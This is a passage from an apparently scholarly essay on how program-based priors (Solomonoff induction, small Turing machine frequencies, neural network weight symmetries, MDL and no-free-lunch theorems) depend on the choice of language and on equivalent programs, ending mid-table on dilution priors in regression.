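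The lower bound comes from huge formulas of the form $\varphi \land t$, where $t$ is a smallest formula for $f$ and $\varphi$ is a tautology (a formula that is always true). Any such formula computes $f$. Each of the $L(f)$ literals in $t$ has to be the right one out of $2k$, which contributes a factor of order $k^{-L(f)}$. The huge remainder $\varphi$ is a tautology with probability of order $1/k$, because nearly all large tautologies contain some $x \lor \bar x$ joined to the rest by OR. Genitrini, Gittenberger and colleagues (2013) calculate this probability as about $3/(4k)$ in *Associative and commutative tree representations for Boolean functions*. For the upper bound, Kozik shows that if a formula computed $f$ with fewer constraints on the literals near its root, one could trim it to a formula for $f$ smaller than $t$, which is impossible.

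In bits, the theorem says that $-\log_2 P_k(f)$ is $(L(f)+1)\log_2 k$ plus a constant. This looks like the coding theorem, but here the constant depends on $f$, and $f$ has to stay fixed while $k$ grows. Most functions of $k$ variables have smallest formulas of exponential size, so the theorem gives no estimate for a typical function. For a fixed number of variables, Chauvin and colleagues prove

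$$\tfrac14 \Big(\tfrac{1}{8k}\Big)^{\ell(f)} \le P_k(f) \le \big(1 + O(1/k)\big)\, e^{-c\,\ell(f)/k^2},$$

where $\ell(f)$ is the number of connectives in the smallest formula and $c$ is a positive constant. These bounds are far apart. For XOR with two variables, the lower one is 0.00006 and the true value is 0.0023. The upper one rules out almost nothing unless $\ell(f)$ is much larger than $k^2$.

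Partial merging changes the prior but not the exponent. Genitrini and colleagues repeated the analysis for formulas in which the order of the operands doesn't matter, for formulas without nested brackets of the same kind, and for both together. Every function's probability keeps its order of magnitude, but the constants change. The constants for True, for example, differ between all the versions.

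The measure of size matters more. *The relation between tree size complexity and probability for Boolean functions* (Daxner, Genitrini and colleagues, 2014) lets a connective take any number of operands and counts connectives as well as literals. The probability of a function $f$ is then of order $k^{-L'(f)}$, where $k$ is the number of variables and $L'(f)$ is the size of the smallest formula for $f$ under this count. The probability of the two constant functions, true and false, does not shrink to zero as $k$ grows, because a typical large formula has on the order of $\sqrt{k}$ literals directly at its root. As in the birthday problem, that many literals make it quite likely that some variable appears there together with its negation, which makes the whole formula constant.

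The shape of the formulas can even leave all the probability on the two constant functions, true and false, in the limit of large formulas. *And/Or trees* (Broutin and Mailler, 2015) proves that this happens when the literal closest to the root gets ever deeper as the formulas grow, as it does in perfectly balanced formulas. Each constant then has limiting probability 1/2.

### Small Turing machines

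Boolean formulas always finish, so they leave out the programs that run forever, which make the universal prior uncomputable. Hector Zenil, Jean-Paul Delahaye and Fernando Soler-Toscano have run similar counts on Turing machines. A Turing machine moves a head along a tape of cells, and its current state and the symbol under the head determine what it writes, where it moves and which state comes next. With two symbols and $n$ states, there are $2n$ combinations of state and symbol and $4n+2$ possible instructions for each, which gives $(4n+2)^{2n}$ machines. For $n = 5$, that is about 26.6 trillion.

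Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues (2012), in *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines*, covered all of these. Symmetries let them skip most machines, and the rest took 18 days on 25 processors. Each machine started on a blank tape and had 500 steps to halt. Its output was the stretch of tape its head had visited. If $D(s)$ is the share of halting machines that output the string $s$, the estimate of its complexity is

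$$K(s) \approx -\log_2 D(s).$$

The string 1011 came from 0.33% of the halting machines, which gives 8.3 bits. Its repetition 10111011 came from about one in two million, which gives 21 bits. The machines produced 99,608 different strings, including every string of up to 11 bits. Among the 7-bit strings, 0000000 and 1111111 were the most frequent, and 1110100 was among the least frequent.

The 500-step limit is a guess, since some 5-state machines halt much later, one of them after 47,176,870 steps. Soler-Toscano and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to the running times and concluded that the share of halting machines they missed was about $10^{-172}$. But in their own sample of 12.3 billion machines, 50 halted between steps 500 and 5,000. That is more than 1 in 100 million of those that halted, far more than they estimated. This share is too small to affect the common strings, but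 the rarest strings in the table have frequencies of about 1 in a billion, so a few late machines could noticeably change the estimates for those strings.

The rankings are stable when the machines are of the same kind. The 4-state machines produced 1,832 strings, and the Spearman rank correlation between the two runs was 0.93, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

The rankings agree much less across different kinds of machine. In *On the Algorithmic Nature of the World*, Zenil and Delahaye (2009) sampled 2,000 3-state Turing machines, 2,000 cellular automata (rows of cells that all update at once by a local rule) and 2,000 tag systems (which delete symbols at the front of a string and append others at the end). They ran the Turing machines and cellular automata for 100 steps and ranked strings by how often they appeared within the outputs. For 4-bit strings, the correlation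 between Turing machines and cellular automata was 0.37, and tag systems had correlations below 0.05 with both. For 7-bit strings, all three correlations were below 0.04. Larger samples might agree better, but these correlations are poor evidence for a common ranking.

*Coding-theorem Like Behaviour and Emergence of the Universal Distribution* (Zenil, Badillo and colleagues, 2017) is more optimistic. It compares Turing machines with three weaker kinds of system: finite transducers, context-free grammars and machines with bounded memory. It reports that all the resulting rankings correlate, and that algorithmic probability accounts for up to 60% of the simplicity bias even in the weakest kind of system.

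In *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (2020), Vitányi objects to calling the results estimates of $K$. Converting frequency to complexity relies on the coding theorem, which holds only up to an additive constant. Vitányi puts that constant at well over 100 bits, while most of the estimated complexities are below 20 bits. *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) defends the method but concedes that applying the coding theorem brings the constant back.

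Vitányi also points out that not every universal machine is a suitable reference machine. Suppose a machine accepts only programs written twice in a row and runs one copy on an ordinary universal machine. It can still compute everything the ordinary machine can, but every complexity doubles, so no constant bounds the difference between the two machines' complexities.

I find no answer to these objections as far as $K$ is concerned.

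However, the frequencies themselves don't depend on the coding theorem. Apart from the late machines, they are the exact class weights of one small language whose programs are all equally long. They show that this language gives much more weight to regular strings, but another language might rank the strings differently.

### Duplicates in symbolic regression

Symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits numerical data, uses expressions that contain free parameters as well as variables. Take a toy language with the variable $x$, parameters that can have any value, and the operations + and ×. With one operation there are 8 expressions, counting all parameters as the same symbol. They describe only 5 families of functions, so 38% are duplicates. With two operations there are 64 expressions and 12 families, so 81% are duplicates. For example, $ax + x$ and $a(bx)$ both describe the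 lines through the origin.

*Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* (2022) describes a program that generates every expression up to a given size and merges duplicates before fitting any parameters. It checks for expressions that differ only in the order of their parts, and for parameters that occur only in combination and could be replaced by one. *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (2025) adds changes of parameter, such as replacing $ax$ with $x/a$. The program repeats its substitutions until it finds no new duplicates. It doesn't need to find them all, because a missed duplicate only leads to an unnecessary fit.

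Merging reduces the computation an exhaustive search needs, but the search still has to stop at fairly small expressions. It covers that restricted space completely. *Symbolic Regression by Exhaustive Search* (2021) contrasts this with genetic programming, which evolves formulas by random variation and explores only part of a much larger space.

### Network weights as programs

A neural network's weights are also a kind of program text, with the architecture as the language. Consider a network with one input and one layer of $h$ units:

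$$f(x) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{h} a_i \tanh(w_i x + c_i).$$

Since $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$, reversing the signs of $a_i$, $w_i$ and $c_i$ together leaves the function unchanged. Reordering the units also leaves it unchanged. Together, these changes give $2^h\, h!$ equivalent settings, about 3.7 billion for $h = 10$.

The number is the same for every network of this width without redundant units, so it cancels when we compare two such networks, if the prior on weights treats all units and both signs alike. A unit is redundant if $a_i = 0$, if $w_i = 0$ (it then only adds a constant), or if another unit has the same $w$ and $c$, or the same $w$ and $c$ with both signs reversed. A network without redundant units is *irreducible*. Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that two irreducible tanh networks compute the same function only if sign reversals and reorderings turn one into the other.

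Networks with redundant units have many more equivalents. If $a_i = 0$, then $w_i$ and $c_i$ can take any values. If two units have the same $w$ and $c$, only the sum of their output weights matters, so a whole line of settings computes the same function. Farrugia-Roberts gives an algorithm that computes a canonical form for every network of this kind in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (2023). In outline, it works as follows:

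1. Remove units with $w_i = 0$ and add their constant output to $b$.
2. Merge units whose $w$ and $c$ match up to sign, and remove any unit whose output weight is now zero.
3. Reverse signs where necessary so that every unit follows the same sign convention.
4. Sort the remaining units in a fixed order.

Two networks are equivalent if and only if this procedure gives the same result for both, so equivalence is decidable here, given exact arithmetic. Running the procedure backwards gives the full equivalence class, which is a union of simple sets of weights, one for each way the units could have merged, changed sign and moved.

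### From equivalent weights to volumes

With continuous weights, the probability of drawing exactly the function that an irreducible network computes is zero. A useful comparison therefore measures how much of the weight space comes close to each function. Suppose a network has two weights, $a$ and $w$, each uniform between −1 and 1, and its error relative to the zero function is $(aw)^2$. The error is below one in a million if $|aw| < 0.001$, which holds for 0.79% of all settings. Now suppose that only two isolated settings, mirror images of each other, match a different target, and that the error near each is the squared distance from it. The settings with an error below one in a million form two discs that cover 0.00016% of the space. The zero function has about 5,000 times as much volume, because only one of the two weights has to be small.

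Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, generalizes this calculation. For a small tolerance $\varepsilon$, the volume of weights with an error below $\varepsilon$ is approximately

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx C\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,\big(\log(1/\varepsilon)\big)^{m-1}.$$

The *learning coefficient* $\lambda$ measures degeneracy, and a lower value means more volume at small tolerances. The whole number $m$ affects only the logarithmic factor. If the error grows quadratically in every direction, $\lambda$ is half the number of weights. In the example, the isolated settings have $\lambda = 1$, and the zero function has $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 2$.

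Apart from the logarithmic factor, halving $\varepsilon$ lowers the log-probability by $\lambda$ bits. The 3.7 billion symmetric copies affect only $C$ and add about 32 bits to the log-probability at any tolerance. A difference in $\lambda$ matters more and more as the tolerance shrinks or, for a Bayesian learner, as the data accumulate.

### Measurements on trained networks

Networks get their weights from training rather than by random sampling, so training could favour different functions from the ones with the largest volumes. The standard training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on small batches of data. Mingard and colleagues tested whether it favours different functions in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). They typically trained between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment from random starting weights, stopped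 each once it classified every training example correctly, and recorded its answers on a test set. They counted networks with the same answers as one function, so the classes are observational.

They then compared how often training found each function with the estimated probability that random weights fitting the training data would produce it. The two correlated strongly, which suggests that training samples functions roughly in proportion to the volume of weight space that produces them. But even a million runs are too few to measure the frequency of a function that turns up once in a billion, so the direct evidence covers only the most frequent functions.

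In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), Mingard and colleagues varied a network's prior over Boolean functions by changing the distribution of its starting weights. They estimated each function's complexity by compressing its complete table of outputs. A wider distribution weakened the preference for simple functions, and the trained networks generalized worse on simple targets. The architecture was the same, so its ability to represent simple functions can't explain the difference. They argue that with ordinary starting weights, the preference for simple functions is strong enough to offset the exponential growth in the number of functions as complexity increases.

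In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) measure the volumes of regions in weight space around individual networks, including language models. They move from the trained weights in random directions until the outputs have changed by a set amount, then estimate the probability that weights drawn from a given distribution fall in the region within those limits. The negative logarithm of this probability serves as a description length. Networks that had overfitted and generalized badly occupied smaller regions than networks that generalized well, and the regions shrank as language models trained.

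It is less clear how much of the class weight such a region contains. A few unusually flat directions can account for most of the volume, and random directions tend to miss them, so the simplest version of the estimate is often a lower bound. Scherlis and Belrose improve it by using information from the optimizer to choose better directions. Even a perfect estimate would leave out the symmetric copies and any distant weights that produce the same behaviour. The symmetric copies matter little when comparing irreducible networks of equal width, but the distant weights could matter a lot if some functions have many more of them than others.

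The correlation with generalization also has two possible explanations. Training may find general solutions because they occupy more volume, or it may find them for another reason, such as their distance from the starting weights, and they may also happen to occupy more volume. Comparing training with random sampling can distinguish these explanations in a way that measuring the region around a finished network can't, but the comparison is feasible only for small networks or for functions that appear in the samples often enough to be counted.

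## How the choice of language changes predictions

Within one language, the weight a program prior assigns depends on which program expresses a function. Summing the weights of equivalent programs removes this dependence from the predictions. The prior also depends on the language itself, which determines how many programs express each function and how long they are. Summing can't remove this second dependence, because the sums differ between languages.

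Take a toy language in which every program consists of two instructions, applied to a number one after the other. Instruction A (codeword 00) adds 1, and D (codeword 01) doubles. Now add an instruction I, with the unused codeword 10, that also adds 1. The old programs keep their texts and the language expresses no new function, but the class weights change:

| Function | Programs before | Weight before | Programs after | Weight after |
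|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x+2$ | AA | 1/16 | AA, AI, IA, II | 4/16 |
| $2x+2$ | AD | 1/16 | AD, ID | 2/16 |
| $2x+1$ | DA | 1/16 | DA, DI | 2/16 |
| $4x$ | DD | 1/16 | DD | 1/16 |

Suppose we learn that the input 1 gives 3, which leaves $x+2$ and $2x+1$ as the candidate functions. For the input 5, the old language assigns probability 1/2 to each of the outputs 7 and 11, while the new one assigns 2/3 to 7. Comments at the end of a program multiply every class weight by the same factor, but a synonym for an instruction increases the weight most for functions whose programs use that instruction most.

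This synonym doesn't affect the shortest-program prior, because I is as long as A, but abbreviations do. If the codeword 11 on its own stood for the whole program DD, $4x$ would have a 2-bit program and would be four times as probable under $S$ as each of the other functions.

Müller gives an extreme case in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. If $s$ is the result of a million coin tosses, an ordinary universal machine almost certainly gives it a weight of around $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. A second machine prints $s$ if its program is the single bit 0, and if the program starts with 1, it runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. This machine is also universal, but it gives $s$ a weight of more than 1/2.

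### What a translator costs

Solomonoff's convergence theorem limits how much damage the language can do to a predictor. Let $\mu$ be the true distribution of the data and $w$ its weight in the mixture $\xi$. Let $d_t$ be the squared error of the $t$-th prediction, that is, the sum of $(\mu(a) - \xi(a))^2$ over the possible next symbols $a$, given the data so far. In the form that Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, use, the theorem says that

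$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbf{E}[d_t] \;\le\; \ln\frac1w,$$

where $\mathbf{E}$ is the average over data from $\mu$. With the weight $w = 2^{-K(\mu)}$, the bound is $K(\mu)\ln 2$. With the summed weight it is $\mathrm{alt}(\mu)\ln 2$, which is never larger.

The proof starts from the limit on a mixture's log loss used above for Friedberg positions, $\ln(\mu(x)/\xi(x)) \le \ln(1/w)$. Both probabilities are products of next-symbol probabilities, so the logarithm is a sum with one term per prediction. By a standard inequality, the expected value of each term is at least the expected squared error of that prediction, so the expected squared errors add up to at most $\ln(1/w)$.

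Suppose some program of $K$ bits prints the data, and the predictor always names the bit that the mixture makes more probable. The predictor can be wrong only if the mixture gave the true bit a probability of at most 1/2, so every mistake at least halves the probability that the mixture gives to the data so far. That probability starts at no more than 1 and never falls below $2^{-K}$, so the predictor makes at most $K$ mistakes, however long the sequence runs.

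By the invariance theorem, changing to a language with a translator of $c$ bits raises $K(\mu)$ by at most $c$, so it raises the error bound by at most $c \ln 2$, or about 69 for a 100-bit translator. If a program prints the data, the same translator adds at most 100 mistakes to the bound.

The total error is finite in every language, so with probability 1 the errors shrink to zero and predictions made with different languages converge. But the bound doesn't restrict when the errors happen, and they may all come at the start. For example, a language could have 100 special programs. The $n$-th is $n-1$ ones followed by a zero, and it prints $n-1$ zeros and then ones forever. Every other program is an ordinary program with 100 ones in front.

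If the data are all zeros, the first special program has half the weight and predicts a 1. The first zero rules it out, but slightly more than half of the remaining weight is again on a 1, because of the second special program. This continues until the predictor has been wrong 100 times in a row. After that, only ordinary programs are left, and the predictions are exactly those of the ordinary language. The difference would hardly be noticeable over a million data points, but with only 80, every prediction would be wrong.

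Nelson Goodman's word "grue" applies to things observed before some date if they are green and to all other things if they are blue. In a language with a short word for grue and a long definition of green, "all emeralds are grue" is a simpler hypothesis than "all emeralds are green".

Hutter expects translators between natural machines to be of reasonable size, and he considers a constant of 100, and perhaps even $2^{30}$, reasonable. But a translator of $2^{30}$ bits would allow about a billion extra mistakes, so it would give no guarantee for most data sets.

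### Agents that never test their prior

A bad choice of language can do permanent damage to an agent that chooses actions. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* for AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent. AIXI's hypotheses are environments, which turn its actions into observations and rewards between 0 and 1. AIXI weights these environments by a universal prior and picks the actions with the highest expected future reward, giving later rewards less weight.

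Choose any computable policy $\pi$ (a rule for selecting actions), however bad, and let $\xi$ be an ordinary universal mixture of environments. Define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. Leike and Hutter combine the two into what they call a *dogmatic prior*:

$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

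This is still a universal mixture, since it contains all of $\xi$ with positive weight. While the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ give every observation the same probability, so their weights stay in the ratio 1 to $\varepsilon$. Deviating earns nothing under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, where 1 is the highest possible reward, so the expected value of deviating is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$. The agent therefore follows $\pi$ for as long as it expects more than $\varepsilon$ from doing so.

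For example, suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 for every bit it predicts correctly, and $\pi$ gets every third bit right. With a small enough $\varepsilon$, the agent sticks to $\pi$ and earns 1/3 per bit on average, while random guessing would earn 1/2. The same kind of prior would be nearly harmless if it were used only for passive prediction, because it contains $\xi$ with weight $\varepsilon/2$ and so adds at most $\ln(2/\varepsilon)$ to the total error, or about 2.8 if $\varepsilon = 1/8$.

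A predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicted, so a hypothesis that keeps causing bad predictions soon loses its weight. An agent, however, sees only what follows the action it took. $\nu$ is wrong only about actions that the agent never takes, so no observation counts against it. AIXI does learn to predict the rewards of its own policy, as Leike and Hutter point out, but it doesn't learn what rewards it misses by not acting differently.

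In the bit-prediction task, an agent that cares only about the next reward deviates from $\pi$ once it has learned when $\pi$ is wrong. It expects almost no reward from following $\pi$ at those steps, so it risks almost nothing by trying the other bit. A single reward for doing so refutes $\nu$. An agent that looks further ahead would risk all the later rewards it expects from following $\pi$.

Leike and Hutter also construct a prior under which every policy is optimal. Suppose the agent has two actions and cares only about its first $m$ steps. On their machine, every program begins with $m$ extra bits, each of which determines whether the machine swaps the two actions at the corresponding step. All $2^m$ patterns of swaps have the same weight, so the observations have the same distribution whatever the agent does. The translator from the ordinary language has $m$ bits, which would allow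 a predictor $m$ extra mistakes, one for every step. Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural because it has no program of $m$ bits or fewer. The result also fails if the agent's lifetime increases while the machine stays the same.

With extra exploration, an agent called BayesExp approaches the best achievable value on average in every computable environment, whichever universal machine defines its prior. But it must try actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous, and it may enter a trap that it can't leave. The agent must therefore either rely on its prior about some actions or accept these risks to test it.

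### Averaging over machines

Müller tried to find a principled way of ruling out strange languages by averaging over all universal machines, with weights that depend on how easily they emulate each other. One machine *emulates* another if putting some fixed string in front of every input makes it behave like the other. The machine with the 1-bit program for $s$ emulates the ordinary machine after reading a single 1, but the ordinary machine needs a string of about a million bits to emulate that machine, because the string has to specify $s$.

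A random walk might provide weights for universal machines. The walk starts at any universal machine, which receives random bits as input. After each bit, the machine processes the rest of its input as some other machine would, and the walk moves to that machine. If one of the two possible bits leads to a machine that isn't universal, the walk takes the other bit. The walk should rarely reach strange machines. If it spent a stable share of its time at each machine in the long run, those shares could serve as the weights.

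No such shares exist. Müller constructs a sequence of universal machines $M_1, M_2, M_3, \dots$ in which $M_i$ reads $i$ bits, turns into an ordinary universal machine if they are all zeros, and otherwise turns into $M_{i+1}$. The probability that a walk starting at $M_1$ never leaves this sequence is

$$\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac34 \cdot \tfrac78 \cdots \approx 0.29.$$

The walk can reach $M_1$ from every universal machine, and each visit to $M_1$ has at least this chance of being the last. So the walk returns to any given machine only finitely often, and every machine's long-run share is zero.

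The shares do exist for some smaller sets of machines, such as machines that reset to a fixed universal machine whenever a certain word appears in the input. But someone has to choose the word and the machine, so an arbitrary choice remains.

Müller traces the failure to a symmetry. If we apply a computable renaming of strings, such as swapping 0s and 1s, to every machine's output, the renamed machines emulate each other exactly as the originals did. If a set of machines contains every renamed version of its machines, a string and its renamings must therefore get the same probability. Renamings can turn any string into infinitely many others, so that probability would have to be zero. If some renamed versions are missing, renaming gives another equally natural set with different string probabilities.

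Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail. This seems right for attempts that use only the relations between machines, but one could still choose a language for other reasons, such as knowledge about the source of the data or a wish to keep adversarial programs out of the prior. Leike and Hutter consider requiring short translators to and from a reference machine, but note that this just moves the choice to the reference machine.

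### Convergence or computability

Computable approximations to the universal prior need not converge to each other, which makes it hard for defenders of Solomonoff prediction to combine their answers to two objections. They can answer the objection that predictions depend on the choice of language by saying that predictions based on different languages converge. They usually answer the objection that nobody can compute the universal prior by saying that we can approximate it.

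An argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963 shows that every computable prior rules out some computable sequence in advance. Let $p$ be any computable probability distribution over infinite binary sequences. Build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which $p$ gives a probability of at most 1/2, given the bits so far. This sequence is computable because $p$ is. But $p$ gives its first $n$ bits a probability of at most $2^{-n}$, so it gives the whole sequence probability zero. The universal prior, by contrast, rules out no computable sequence.

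Different approximations can rule out different sequences. Suppose one treats the data as fair coin flips, and another divides its weight equally between fair coin flips and "zeros forever". As a run of zeros grows, the second approximation's probability that every future bit will be zero approaches 1. The first keeps that probability at 0 and still gives the next bit a probability of 1/2 of being zero.

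So there is a dilemma. One can keep the guarantee of convergence and accept a prior that nobody can use, or use a computable prior and accept that the choice of language or method of approximation may matter forever. There are several replies:

- One could hold the universal prior as one's real prior and treat the approximation as a calculating aid. But it isn't clear what it would mean for a physical agent to have a prior that it can neither represent nor act on.
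- One could accept only approximations that agree about which events have probability zero. These do converge, but by Putnam's argument they all rule out some of the same computable sequences, so the method is no longer universal.
- One could accept that a prior expresses substantive beliefs, as subjective Bayesians have always said. This gives up the claim to a neutral starting point.

I think the dilemma defeats the claim to universality but matters less for approximation in practice. If two computable mixtures both contain the true distribution, both converge to it, each with its own bound of $\ln(1/w)$. They can keep disagreeing only if at least one omits the true distribution. A broad enough computable class can make that unlikely for the data we expect to see.

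Approximation can also bring back the dependence on program texts within one language. If the approximation drops every program that exceeds a time limit, a function loses the weight of its slow programs, and the sum over the rest is less than the full weight of its equivalence class.

### Predicting with a single program

A predictor can use only the best program instead of summing over all of them. Poland and Hutter study this approach for any countable set of hypotheses, under the name *minimum description length* (MDL). The best hypothesis has the highest product of its prior weight and the probability it gives to the data. For deterministic programs with weights $2^{-\text{length}}$, it is the shortest program that fits the data.

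*Static* minimum description length (MDL) prediction finds the best hypothesis for the data so far and predicts with it alone. Training one neural network with a complexity penalty is roughly static MDL. *Dynamic* MDL appends each possible next symbol to the data, finds the best hypothesis for each extended sequence, and compares the resulting scores. The table gives the bounds on total squared error when the true distribution is among the hypotheses and has weight $w$.

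| Predictor | Bound | Bound for $w = 2^{-20}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | $\ln(1/w)$ | 14 |
| Dynamic MDL, rescaled to sum to 1 | $1/w + \ln(1/w)$ | about 1 million |
| Static MDL | $21/w$ | about 22 million |

The bound grows in proportion to the complexity of the truth for the mixture, but exponentially for MDL. Poland and Hutter give an example in which dynamic MDL actually performs this badly. Suppose there are 1,000 hypotheses with equal weights, and the true one predicts ones forever. Each of the others predicts a permanent switch from ones to zeros at a different one of the first 999 positions.

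At each of these positions, one surviving hypothesis predicts a zero and all the others predict a one. Dynamic MDL compares only the best hypothesis for each symbol. These have equal weights, so it gives both symbols a probability of 1/2, and its total squared error after 999 predictions is 499.5. The mixture counts all $k$ remaining hypotheses, so it gives a zero a probability of only $1/k$, and its total squared error is about 1.3. Static MDL can do even worse than dynamic MDL, since it may break every tie in favour of the hypothesis that is about to fail.

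The mixture has an advantage here because it counts inequivalent hypotheses that agree about the next symbol. Equivalent programs play no part, since all 1,000 hypotheses eventually make different predictions. A predictor that keeps one shortest program per function, but still averages over functions, is much safer. The true function then has weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so the bound of $K(\mu)\ln 2$ still holds. The exponential loss becomes possible only when the predictor also discards the other functions.

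The gap isn't always so harmful. In another of Poland and Hutter's examples, the hypotheses are coins, one fair and the others with biases ever closer to zero. If the fair coin is the true hypothesis, MDL's total error is again proportional to $1/w$. But the error at step $n$ falls roughly as $1/n$ for a very long time, so the total builds up from many tiny errors, which Poland and Hutter consider tolerable in practice. *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences* examines which sets of hypotheses let MDL come close to the mixture's performance.

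Prediction can fail on noisy data if the hypotheses are only deterministic programs. *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity* examines the predictor that replaces $M(x)$ with $2^{-Km(x)}$, the weight of the shortest program whose output begins with $x$. On a computable sequence, the excess probability it gives to wrong symbols may vanish slowly. On random data, its predictions may not converge.

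Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 2/3. $Km$ is a whole number of bits, so the ratio $2^{-Km(xb)}/2^{-Km(x)}$ is always 1, 1/2, 1/4 or a smaller power of 1/2, and it cannot converge to 2/3. $M$'s prediction does converge to 2/3, although the two priors assign very similar weights to whole strings. Hutter doesn't suggest that the shortest program fails on sequences that occur in practice, and thinks modest further assumptions about the data may be enough to prove that it predicts well.

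## Whether a prior should ignore how programs are written

Programs are notation for functions, and it seems odd that a belief about the world should depend on notation. This thought supports two different demands on a prior:

- The weaker demand is that equivalent programs count as one hypothesis, so a function gets no extra weight for having many programs.
- The stronger demand is that the weights don't depend on syntax at all. If we relabel the functions, so that each text stands for a different one, every function must keep its weight.

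The shortest-program prior $S$ and the canonical prior $C$ meet the weaker demand but not the stronger one, because the length of one program's text still determines each function's weight. The summed prior $W$ meets neither, because it groups equivalent programs but still gives more weight to a function with more programs.

### Relabelling forces equal weights

For any two functions $f$ and $g$, one relabelling swaps them and leaves all others alone. If this swap doesn't change the weights, $f$ and $g$ have equal weight. The stronger requirement, that no relabelling changes the weights, therefore gives all functions equal weight.

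No prior can weight all the functions of a universal language equally, because there are infinitely many of them. Equal weights would add up to infinity if positive and to zero otherwise, but a prior's weights must add up to one. Including functions that no program computes doesn't help. Fair coin flips do define a uniform distribution over all infinite binary sequences, but it gives the sequences that programs can print a total probability of zero. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, cite Schurz's objection that such a prior assigns probability one to an irregular world before any data are seen.

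Equal weights are possible on a finite list, but they make learning impossible. Suppose each function assigns 0 or 1 to each of $n$ inputs, so there are $2^n$ functions. After we have seen $k$ outputs, $2^{n-k}$ functions remain, and half of them give 1 on any unseen input. The probability of a 1 is therefore 1/2, whatever the data. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give the example of a sky that has been blue for 1,000 years but, under a uniform prior, is as likely to be green as blue tomorrow.

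The core of the *no-free-lunch theorem*, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved in the 1990s, is that every prediction rule has the same average error if all histories are equally likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate it with someone who predicts on three mornings whether breakfast will be tasty. There are 8 possible histories and 128 rules for predicting each morning from the ones before. Every rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. Its average error is therefore 1/2, whether it expects patterns to continue or always expects them to break.

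Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the uniform average already assumes that nothing can be learned. Wolpert had also argued that, for any two algorithms, as many priors favour the first as favour the second, but this count likewise treats all priors as equal. A weaker conclusion holds without any averaging, namely that every rule that maps data to predictions does badly in some situations where another rule does well.

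Weaker invariance requirements can still allow learning. If the prior must stay the same only when inputs are relabeled, then functions with the same number of 1s must have equal weight. One such prior chooses the number of 1s uniformly, then chooses uniformly among the functions with that number. After nine 1s in ten observations, it assigns a probability of 10/12 to the next output being 1.

Under the same invariance, all algorithms for optimization, the search for an input with a high output, do equally well on average. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, by Igel and Toussaint, shows that this happens exactly when functions that take the same values equally often have equal weights, a condition that *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) calls block uniformity. Under such a prior, the values seen so far may indicate how common high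 values are, but not where to look for them.

### What a language must still supply

Lattimore and Hutter respond to the no-free-lunch theorem by replacing the uniform prior with the universal prior $M$, rescaled to an ordinary probability distribution. They prove that some algorithm then beats random guessing when $n$ is large and all but a fixed number $k$ of the $2^n$ inputs have known labels. If all known labels are 1, the algorithm predicts that the rest are 1. "Always 1" has a short program, so its weight stays above a fixed positive bound as $n$ grows, while the weights of the other $2^k - 1$ ways to label the remaining inputs shrink towards zero. Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak" because the advantage may be tiny.

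Lattimore and Hutter get a more useful bound for a classifier that picks the simplest function consistent with the training data. Suppose a small random share $\theta$ of $n$ inputs is labelled, and the true function has a complexity of $k$ bits. The classifier's error rate on the other inputs is then at most about $2k/(n\theta)$. For a 100-bit function and 10,000 labelled inputs out of a million, the bound is 2%. This leaves out constants that they put at around 100 to 500 bits for a natural machine, which could add several percentage points here.

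The labelled inputs also have to vary. If the true label of a four-bit string is its first bit, and the training data are the eight strings that start with 0, the simplest consistent function is probably "always 0", which is wrong on all eight remaining strings.

Lattimore and Hutter describe the preference for simplicity as universal, meaning that it favours no kind of structure over another. This holds only up to constants that depend on the machine, and those constants can dominate when data are scarce. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) notes that a preference for simplicity is enough for learning on data of low complexity, but that almost all strings of a given length have nearly maximal complexity. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) argues more generally that one can justify a learning method relative to a chosen class of hypotheses, but that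 no class has an absolute justification.

So a language has to determine which functions come first. Since the weights add up to at most 1, no more than 1,000 functions can have a weight of 1/1,000 or more, and something has to select them. A designer could select them by their outputs instead of their texts, for example by favouring increasing functions. But that also violates invariance under relabelling, and the choice of favoured properties then determines which functions come first, as the choice of language did before.

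### Duplicate models in statistics

The weaker demand can at least be met, and statisticians have a practical reason for it. In regression, a model predicts a quantity from some subset of the available variables, so $p$ variables give $2^p$ models. A common default gives all models the same prior probability. George (2010), in *Dilution Priors*, considers the case where one variable is unrelated to the others and the others are nearly identical.

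Suppose we want to predict house prices from the distance to the city centre and ten almost identical measurements of floor area. There are 2,048 models, but they amount to only four hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Number of models | Uniform prior | Dilution prior |
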